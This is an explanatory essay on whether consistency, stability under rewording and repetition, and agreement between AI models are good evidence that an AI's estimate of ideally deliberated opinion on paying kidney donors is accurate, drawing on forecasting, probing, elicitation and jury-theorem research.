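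Passing the further-reflection check is weak evidence of accuracy, since more than one outcome can be stable. Deliberators who had settled at 20% might be just as unlikely to move as those who had settled at 80%. Fluri and colleagues point out a related gap in their own method. When a prediction influences the event it is about, several predictions could each come true if announced, and their checks can't distinguish between them.

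### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Forecasting lets researchers test whether consistency goes with accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues followed up the earlier work with ten rules of probability and a common unit for measuring how badly a model breaks them.

The unit is the profit that someone could make by betting against the model. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues use a more refined betting market, in which the guaranteed profit from probabilities p for an event and q for its negation is

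profit = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the threshold for a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation rule on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions.

They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency, measured by betting profit, and Brier score for some of the rules. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

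| Rule | Prediction-market questions | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | -0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | -0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

So consistency tracked accuracy overall, though some rules were useless or worse on one set of questions. This is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so all ten consistency rules together predicted accuracy only a little better than an exam would have. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

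They mention that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules. Checking all ten of their rules shows that it passes seven. It fails the conditional rules, which multiply probabilities, because 50% of 50% is 25%. This may help explain why those rules were better guides to accuracy. An AI that answered 50% to every question about ideal deliberation would pass and fail the same rules, so a tester should include conditional ones.

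For the kidney figure, the evidence is encouraging but indirect. It suggests that if two AIs differ greatly in consistency, we should usually trust the more consistent one more. It doesn't show how close either one is to the truth, or whether consistency would still correlate with accuracy on questions about what people would conclude after unlimited time.

### Why a coherent set of claims can be false

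Philosophers have argued over a general version of this problem. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, many authors also claim that coherence indicates truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) used probability theory to test that claim.

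Suppose three independent sources each assert one claim about the kidney deliberation. Let a₀ be the probability, before anyone speaks, that all three claims are true, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the probabilities that exactly one, two or three are false. Let x be how often a source asserts a claim when it is false, divided by how often it does so when the claim is true. A good source has an x near 0, and a worthless one has an x of 1. After all three have spoken, the probability that every claim is true is

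a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Two invented sets, A and B, contain three claims each, and both start with a 10% chance of being entirely true. Set A has a 30% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 60% chance of containing three. Set B has a 10% chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 80% chance of containing exactly two.

| | Good sources (x = 0.1) | Poor sources (x = 0.5) |
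|---|---|---|
| Set A | 77% | 31% |
| Set B | 85% | 29% |

Set B is more likely to be true than set A if the sources are good, but less likely if they are poor. So whichever set we call more coherent, it will be the less probable one at some level of source reliability. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no ranking of sets by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even when the sets start out equally probable and the sources are equally reliable. Olsson proved a similar result for numerical measures of coherence, which holds even under conditions that favour the coherentist, where the reports are independent and each has some credibility of its own.

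If x is 1, the separate reports carry no evidence, so their consistency with each other adds none, and the formula gives a₀, the probability we started with. One AI's answers about women, men and all adults are also far from independent. They are like one witness's answers to three questions, and a careful witness can give answers that are consistent but false.

### Looking for truth inside a language model

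Machine learning researchers have tried to use consistency for more than catching errors. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", add "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and record the activations for both. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability, without telling it any right answers. If the probe gives p₁ for the "Yes" copy and p₂ for the "No" copy, training tries to minimise

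(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term stops the probe from answering 50% every time. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies such consistency properties and that few other features in a language model are likely to do so.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe based on any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both terms perfectly. For example, a probe could give p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 if the question contains the letter z, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 if it doesn't. Both terms would then always be zero, even though the probe's outputs wouldn't depend on any facts about cats.

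The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Many of the resulting probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, while their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

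They suspect that adding further rules won't solve the problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. This objection applies fully to the kidney figure. Surveys of today's adults also count people, so their results obey every rule for shares as long as each respondent is consistent. An AI that reported current opinion as the result of ideal deliberation could pass every one of those checks and be wrong about every policy on which deliberation would change people's minds.

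### When coherence does find the right answer

A more successful method shows that coherence can sometimes do a great deal. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, in which a model labels a set of examples itself and is then trained on its own labels. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

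score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is how confidently the model can predict each label from all the other labelled examples, and α sets its weight in the score. The search starts from a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape a bad start.

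The table compares the accuracy of the resulting models with that of models trained on supplied labels, and with contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

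The supplied labels were correct answers for the maths and misconception tasks, and ordinary human judgements for the replies. Wen and colleagues also tried a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their method was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for human annotators.

Avoiding contradictions explains only part of the method's success. When Wen and colleagues removed the term that penalizes them, results on the misconception task got only moderately worse. On the replies task the term was essential, because without it the method almost always gave every example the same label. They credit most of their success to mutual predictability, which depends on concepts the model already has.

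They also built a task to make the method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and labelled a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun". The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than random guessing. The labels it found may have been coherent, but nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favoured mentioning the sun.

So the method works when the concept people want is salient to the model, meaning the pattern it most readily picks up from the examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly shows in theory that making a model more coherent improves it when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that produced the data. Nobody has evidence that pretrained models approximate ideal deliberation this well. Training text contains many opinions about selling kidneys but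 nothing written by people who had deliberated under ideal conditions, so what people think now is probably more salient to the model than what they would conclude after ideal deliberation.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature is more salient than the truth. They applied several methods, including a relative of internal coherence maximization that needs less compute, to statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched its political leaning better than its correctness. They also mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should be confident about the maths and give the political claims middling scores,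 but the methods were about as confident about the politics. They concede that the mixture was unrealistic. Still, the kidney question is partly about what ought to be done, and an overconfident figure for it would look no different from a well-founded one.

### Training a model to pass

If developers know that people will judge their AI by its consistency, they can train it to be consistent. Fluri and colleagues tried a milder approach, instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious failures of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%.

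Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a forecasting model several related questions and replaces its answers with consistent ones. If the model gives 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, the program changes them to about 45% and 55%. This made the forecasts more consistent under the rules the program used. It did not reliably make them more consistent under other rules, or more accurate, since two wrong answers can be made consistent and still be wrong.

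Internal coherence maximization did improve accuracy, so training for coherence can help. The difference seems to be that its search uses what the model already understands about a concept across thousands of examples, while the forecasting program only adjusts a few numbers until they add up. A developer could pass the checks on kidney payments by adjusting numbers in the same way, and passing would then be almost no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

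Neumann and colleagues warn that training directly on their test would invite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people make it a target. They suggest developing a complete set of constraints, both necessary and sufficient for good simulated opinions. For ideal deliberation, rules that only relate the AI's figures to one another can't be sufficient, because any imaginary population of consistent people would satisfy them, whatever its views. A more modest option is for testers to keep some rules secret. Since the gains in Paleka and colleagues' experiment didn't carry over to rules outside the training, a model that had only learned to pass the published checks would probably still fail some of the hidden ones.

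## Does a stable answer under rewording and repetition show accuracy?

Suppose the AI estimates 70% support for paying kidney donors when the question mentions the case for payment first, and 58% when it mentions the case against first. The order in the question doesn't change what ideal deliberators would conclude, because they would hear both cases in full. So at least one estimate is off by 6 percentage points or more.

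Testers can look for such gaps by changing things that should or should not affect the estimate and seeing whether it changes.

| Change | What the estimate should do |
|---|---|
| "People who give a kidney while alive" replaces "living kidney donors" | Stay the same |
| "Oppose" comes before "favour" in the list of answers | Stay the same |
| The tester asks again in a new conversation | Stay the same, apart from random variation |
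| The tester stipulates that donors have much worse health twenty years later | Fall |
| The deliberators come from a different country | Probably change |

A good test needs both changes that should affect the answer and changes that shouldn't. An AI that answers 70% to everything passes the first three rows and fails the last two. An AI that picks figures at random changes its answer whether or not the facts change.

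People can disagree about which kind a change is. "Compensating" donors looks like a synonym for "paying" them, but some deliberators might accept compensation for lost earnings and reject payment for the kidney itself. The last row is also uncertain. If ideal deliberation would bring two countries to the same view, as Rawls's veil of ignorance nearly guarantees, the AI should give the same figure for both.

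### A grid of wordings and samples

To run the first kind of test, the tester writes several versions of the question and asks other people to confirm that the versions mean the same thing. She then asks the AI each version several times, in separate conversations. The AI's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, has to be above zero. Otherwise the AI will give nearly the same answer each time a version is repeated, and the repetition will tell us little. Here are invented results for four wordings, with five samples of each.

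| Wording | Five answers (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78, 72, 75, 71, 79 | 75 |
| Case for payment first | 80, 84, 77, 81, 78 | 80 |
| Case against payment first | 65, 61, 68, 66, 65 | 65 |
| Long and legalistic | 57, 62, 63, 59, 59 | 60 |

In this case, rewording the question changes the answer much more than repeating it does. Repeated answers to the same wording have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their average) of about 3 points, while the averages for the four wordings have a standard deviation of about 9 points. A tester who had used only the plain wording would have seen five answers within 4 points of 75% and thought the AI was stable.

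The average of all twenty answers is 70%. With a different set of four wordings, it would typically be 4 or 5 points higher or lower. If the tester collects 200 answers by asking each of the four wordings 50 times, that uncertainty hardly changes, because she still has only four wordings. If she writes 40 wordings and asks each five times, it falls to about 1.4 points.

We can think of each answer as a sum:

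answer = truth + common bias + wording effect + sampling error

Averaging over many samples and wordings shrinks the last two terms but not the common bias, which is the part of the error that is the same in every answer. Suppose ideal deliberators would divide 55% to 45% in favour of payment. The common bias is then 15 points, and all twenty answers in the table are too high. With 40 wordings the average would still be about 70%, and the tester would be more confident in the wrong figure.

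For the second kind of test, the tester runs the grid again but stipulates that donors' health suffers badly in the long run. The deliberators already have full information, so she has to describe a different world rather than have them learn something new. Suppose the four averages fall to 55%, 64%, 47% and 42%. The falls are 20, 16, 18 and 18 points, which vary much less than the averages did because the tester is comparing each wording with itself.

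The AI passes, since its estimate moved in the right direction by far more than the noise. But the bias common to both estimates also cancels in this comparison. If the true share would fall from 55% to 37%, the AI has the size of the change exactly right even though both of its figures are 15 points too high.

An AI that reports current opinion as the result of ideal deliberation could also pass, since news of harm to donors would put ordinary people off too. The tester can make this less likely by stipulating that donors' health suffers but that nobody has published the studies. Current opinion would then stay the same, while fully informed deliberators would know about the harm. If the AI's figure for ideal deliberation doesn't fall, it is probably a figure for current opinion.

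### How stable are answers to questions about values?

Early studies found little stability. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers without this constraint, and that forced answers depended on how the models were forced. Answers also changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompts and when they allowed open-ended replies.

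Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more consistency than earlier work had. They compared models' answers to 8,000 questions, covering more than 300 topics, across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and four languages. The larger models were about as consistent as the study's 165 human participants, or more so. Moore and colleagues suggest that their results differ partly because earlier work tested smaller models.

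The models were less consistent on controversial topics, which surely include kidney payments. On Moore and colleagues' scale, 0 is perfect consistency and 0.46 is the worst possible score for a question with two answers. Across related questions, Meta's Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia may be reasonable, since a person can think it morally wrong and still want it to be legal. Moore and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but "not sufficient" for the behaviour people want from a model.

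Small changes of format can change a model's answer even when the wording of the question stays the same. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Someone comparing a model's values with those of various countries could therefore reach a different result just by listing the options in reverse.

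In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries. It ranked the countries when it had to express a preference, but when it could also answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison. Adding a neutral option is more than a rewording because it gives the model another possible answer. For the kidney question, this result suggests that testers should let the AI report how many deliberators would be undecided.

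Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld because the way researchers had presented the options had distorted the results.

A model's answers can vary and still lean the same way on average. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Rozado found in 2024 that models' political leanings pointed in the same direction across a range of questionnaires, which is therefore compatible with what Röttger and colleagues found. If a leaning like this affects the AI's estimate of what deliberators would conclude, it would probably affect every wording of the kidney question, so a larger grid wouldn't expose it.

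### Yes, no and doing nothing

Some biases appear only when the tester reverses what a "yes" means. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people, a tendency known as omission bias. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change their decision even when the physical action was the same.

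The newer *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by describing each of 218 hard moral choices twice, with the same two outcomes but a different default. In the kidney example, one version would say that payments will begin only if parliament votes for them, and ask whether it should. The other would say that payments will begin next month unless parliament votes to stop them, and ask whether it should stop them. Answering "no" to both means opposing payment in the first case and allowing it in the second.

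Lee and colleagues tested eight models, which answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs. Within each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both in 23% of pairs, which is just as inconsistent. They then tested five more models, some of them more recent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both in 18% of pairs and Grok 4.3 in 12%, and Grok 4.3 also answered "yes" to both in 15%. So the inconsistency persisted in these two models, although neither is its developer's newest.

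They then tried four ways of prompting the original eight models to do better. The table shows the averages.

| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
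| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Asking the models to imagine the reversed default, which is close to asking them to run the test on themselves, nearly doubled how often they answered "no" both times. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early may then rationalize it. Thinking before answering helped, though part of the improvement came from models switching to "yes" both times.

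These rates come from cases that Lee and colleagues selected for dividing a panel of simulated philosophers, all played by one language model. On cases drawn at random from the full set, the average rate of answering "no" to both was 17% rather than 30%.

Whether these answers are mistakes is also debatable. Many people think causing a harm is worse than allowing it, and they can consistently decline to act in both versions. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either acting or not acting is morally better. Ideal deliberators might also care about the default, for example because people have already made plans around payments due to begin next month. A tester who wants to ignore the default therefore has to say so when she defines the procedure.

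The negation rule, which reverses a plain yes-or-no question without changing the default, is less controversial, and it can expose a bias that all the answers share. Suppose the AI leans towards "no" by 10 points. Asked what share of deliberators would say yes to "donors should receive payment", it answers 60%. Asked the same about "donors should not receive payment", it answers 20%, which implies that 80% favour payment if nobody is undecided. The lean causes the 20-point gap, and averaging 60% and 80% removes it. A grid containing only questions in the first form would have given about 60% every time.

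### Do the estimates move when they should?

Researchers have run sensitivity tests on current opinion, where surveys supply the right answers. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would, then measured how far the replies were from what people in those countries had said. On average, the gap between a model and a country was 6.14 times the gap between one country and another. After the researchers optimized the prompts with software, it was still 1.94 times as large. So, on average, another country's survey answers would have been a better guide to a country's opinions than the model's replies.

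*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that its models gave very similar answers for all countries, near the middle of nearly every scale and far from the survey values. A model like that could do well on rewording tests because it gives roughly the same answer whatever the question. Moore and colleagues also found that naming a value such as universalism in the prompt affected models' answers less than naming values unrelated to the question.

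These results don't show that an AI would be wrong about ideal deliberators from different countries, who might differ less than today's citizens do. Newer models may also track populations better. But if a model misses differences between countries that surveys have measured, we have little reason to trust its estimates of how those countries would differ after deliberation.

### Stable answers that are wrong

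On questions with an answer key, researchers can count how often a stable answer is false. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count a wrong answer as a *self-consistent error* only if the model's top answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested nine model sizes from the Qwen and Llama families on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

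Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors, including one that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. They scored each method by how often it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 50%. The sampling method scored between 82% and 92% on inconsistent errors and between 36% and 54% on self-consistent ones. Self-consistent errors give the method no variation to detect, so a tester who relies on repetition will miss them. The researchers didn't establish what causes these errors, though they mention common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and the test covered only factual questions.

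Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied repetition on a larger scale. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course ran questions 50 times each on three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, producing 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer, then checked whether that answer was correct.

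Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every comparison, but the correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59. The full GPT-4.1, which Ding treats as the frontier model, was the most consistent on GPQA. At least 40 of its 50 samples gave the same answer on 77% of entries, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%).

We can use Ding's figures to estimate how informative this check was. GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of all GPQA entries and on 52% of the entries with high agreement, which counted as passing. A pass should therefore have raised a user's confidence by only about 4 points. About 83% of the model's right answers passed, as did about 71% of its wrong ones. For GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, a pass should have raised confidence from 52% to 64%, so the check was more informative for the less consistent model.

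Repetition may also have hidden a bias that rewording would reveal. Ding found that shuffling the four options on GPQA removed part of the models' apparent confidence, so some of that confidence came from a preference for certain positions in the list. If a tester asks the same question 50 times with the options in the same order, that preference looks like agreement about the science.

The study is limited because participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison with recorded versions on 48 GPQA questions, sampling each question 20 times. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mini model's (average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right 48% of the time. The sample was too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide to correctness for the larger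 model. The recorded version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so "frontier" describes its rank within its model family better than its rank among current models.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to see why wrong answers agree. They supposed that, for each question, a model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer, and that each sample is drawn independently. They estimated these probabilities from some participants' runs and used them to simulate the others. In runs where the majority was wrong, the simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. In a new experiment with five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulations reproduced practically all of it. The new experiment also used a different procedure, so Zhang and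 colleagues caution that they can't say whether the difference comes from the models.

If this is roughly right, more samples only help estimate more precisely how often the AI gives each answer, and even fifty samples can't show whether its answers about kidney payments tend towards the truth.

These studies could all count wrong answers because the correct answers were already known. No such answers exist for ideal deliberation, and applying an error rate from other questions is risky because the rate varies a lot even within Ding's study. When GPT-4.1 mini answered GPQA questions directly, 39% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 28% when it reasoned step by step first. There is some reason to expect a higher error rate for ideal deliberation, since training text contains correct answers to many science questions but no answers from ideal deliberators.

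## Does agreement between different AI models show accuracy?

Asking one AI the same question fifty times mostly shows how often it gives each answer. But five AI models from different companies might all estimate that about 70% of adults would favour paying kidney donors after ideal deliberation. Five witnesses who have never met and all describe a blue van are probably right, and the models' agreement seems to deserve similar trust.

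The argument that agreement shows accuracy has three premises. Each model has some skill at finding the right answer. The models' errors are *conditionally independent*, which means that, given the true answer, knowing one model's mistakes doesn't help predict another's. And there are many ways to be wrong, so models that err independently rarely make the same mistake.

If the premises hold, even poor models can provide strong evidence when they agree. For example, a scale from 0% to 100% might have 20 bands, with each model having a 30% chance of choosing the right band and otherwise picking one of the other 19 at random. Two models would then both choose the right band 9% of the time and the same wrong band about 2.6% of the time, so when they agree they would be right about 78% of the time. When three agree, they would be right about 97% of the time.

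In practice, some wrong figures are more likely than others, since a model might well repeat a recent opinion poll or say 50%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. For such questions, the argument from agreement to accuracy depends entirely on the models' skill and independence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet proved a version of the argument for yes-or-no questions in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 92% of the time with eleven.

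The theorem assumes that one answer is correct however people vote. Idealized deliberation meets this condition if it has a definite outcome. The theorem also requires voters to be independent, which is harder to achieve. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who vote in secret and never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because of common causes. For example, a convincing liar in the witness box can mislead the whole jury. Mistakes by AI models from rival companies also have many common causes, since developers train the models on much of the same text.

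Theorists have tried to defend the theorem by holding the common causes fixed. Given exactly the evidence the jury heard, the jurors' errors may be independent of one another. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more often than not on that evidence, which is implausible if the main witness lied. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence, because the assumptions that make one plausible tend to undermine the other.

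A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. Suppose the training text supports the right answer on 80% of questions and the wrong answer on the other 20%, and each model is right 80% of the time on the first group and 20% of the time on the second. A single model is then right on 68% of all questions. Adding models raises the majority's accuracy towards 80% but never past it, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong on the misleading questions. If the kidney question is one of those, the majority of a hundred models is more likely to be wrong than the majority of three.

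The limit might not apply if every voter gathered new evidence, as when several chemists each run their own experiment on the same liquid. But five AI models that answer from their training text add no new evidence about how people deliberate.

### When scientific models agree

Biologists had a similar argument about simplified models of populations. Every such model leaves things out, so Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that scientists treat the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. His slogan was "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). If the models' results agree, they probably don't depend on any one simplification.

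Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins had not properly defined the method, and that agreement between models adds no observations of the world. For example, five models of a rabbit population that all assume unlimited food could all predict endless growth. Their agreement would usefully show that the prediction doesn't depend on how each model treats foxes, but the prediction would still be wrong because food is limited.

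Philosophers later had this dispute about climate models. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker asked under what conditions agreement would show that a prediction is likely to be true, and concluded that the climate models of the time did not meet them, at least for the interesting predictions about future change. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), Elisabeth Lloyd argued that agreement can support a causal claim when the models all include that cause, differ in other assumptions that have independent support, and repeatedly reproduce what scientists have observed.

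I think Lloyd's conditions are reasonable, but AI estimates of ideal deliberation can't meet the last one. Climate models can reproduce the warming of the twentieth century, whereas AI models can at most reproduce the results of surveys and real discussions, which are evidence about a different process from ideal deliberation.

Whether agreement is a sign of accuracy also depends on the claim. Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude one another. "Most deliberators would favour payment" excludes "most would oppose it", so agreement on one could count against the other. But if five models agree that deliberators would worry about donors' health, that is little evidence of whether they would also worry about exploitation.

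### Calculating accuracy from agreement

If errors are conditionally independent, agreement is enough to calculate how accurate each source is, even when no right answers are known. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of clinicians who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) did the same for two medical tests, both given to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields three independent figures, because the shares of people with each of the four combinations of results must add up to 100%. That gives six figures for six unknowns: the rate of disease in each population, and how often each test misses a sick person or wrongly flags a healthy one.

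The simplest case for AI needs three models and a set of yes-or-no questions. Assume that each model is as likely to be right when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the first two models. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

For each model let c = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For each pair let m = 2 × agreement − 1. The equation then simplifies to

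m₁₂ = c₁ × c₂

The other two pairs give m₁₃ = c₁ × c₃ and m₂₃ = c₂ × c₃. Multiplying the first two of these and dividing by the third removes c₂ and c₃:

c₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ ÷ m₂₃)

Suppose the first model agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. The m values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first model is 90% accurate. The same method gives an accuracy of 80% for the second model and 70% for the third. If all three pairs agree 82% of the time, every m is 0.64, every c is 0.8, and all three models are 90% accurate.

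If models err independently on yes/no questions, any two of them will agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or only 10% of the time. Inferring accuracy from agreement therefore requires assuming that the models do better than guessing. That assumption seems reasonable for general knowledge, but less so for questions on which deliberation would overturn a common opinion.

### The same votes from a shared belief

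Now suppose the three models' answers all derive from one belief that they share, such as the opinion that dominates their training text. The belief is right on 60% of the questions. Each model reports it faithfully 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer the other 10%, independently of the others. Two models agree when both report the belief or both depart from it:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

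A model is right when it reports a true belief or departs from a false one:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

The formula still gives 90%, which is how accurately each model reports the belief.

| | Independent models | Models with a shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair agrees | 82% | 82% |
| All three agree | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 90% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy of each model | 90% | 58% |
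| Actual accuracy of the majority | 97% | 59% |
| Actual accuracy when all three agree | 99.9% | 60% |

Collecting more votes can't tell us whether the models' votes follow the truth or a shared belief that may be wrong. If the shared belief is yes as often as the true answer is yes, each pattern of votes is as common in one case as in the other. Adding a fourth or a fortieth model that draws on the same belief doesn't help, because the calculation only requires some hidden answer that explains the votes, and a popular mistake can explain them as well as the truth can.

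A few dozen known answers would usually be enough to tell 90% from 58%, but there are none for what idealized deliberation would conclude. For the kidney question, the obvious candidates for the shared belief are current public opinion and the opinion of people who write about organ donation.

### How often models make the same mistake

The counterexample matters only if models share errors in practice. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

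The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and two people who had never read the same books might choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects for how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. For someone relying on agreement, though, it makes little difference whether the models share a flaw or the question has a tempting wrong option, because they agree on a wrong answer either way.

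Besides choosing the same wrong option, models may also tend to miss the same questions, which makes their agreement even weaker evidence of accuracy. If two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, their accuracy when they agree falls to 90%. If they also miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 20% of questions instead of 9%, it falls to 83%.

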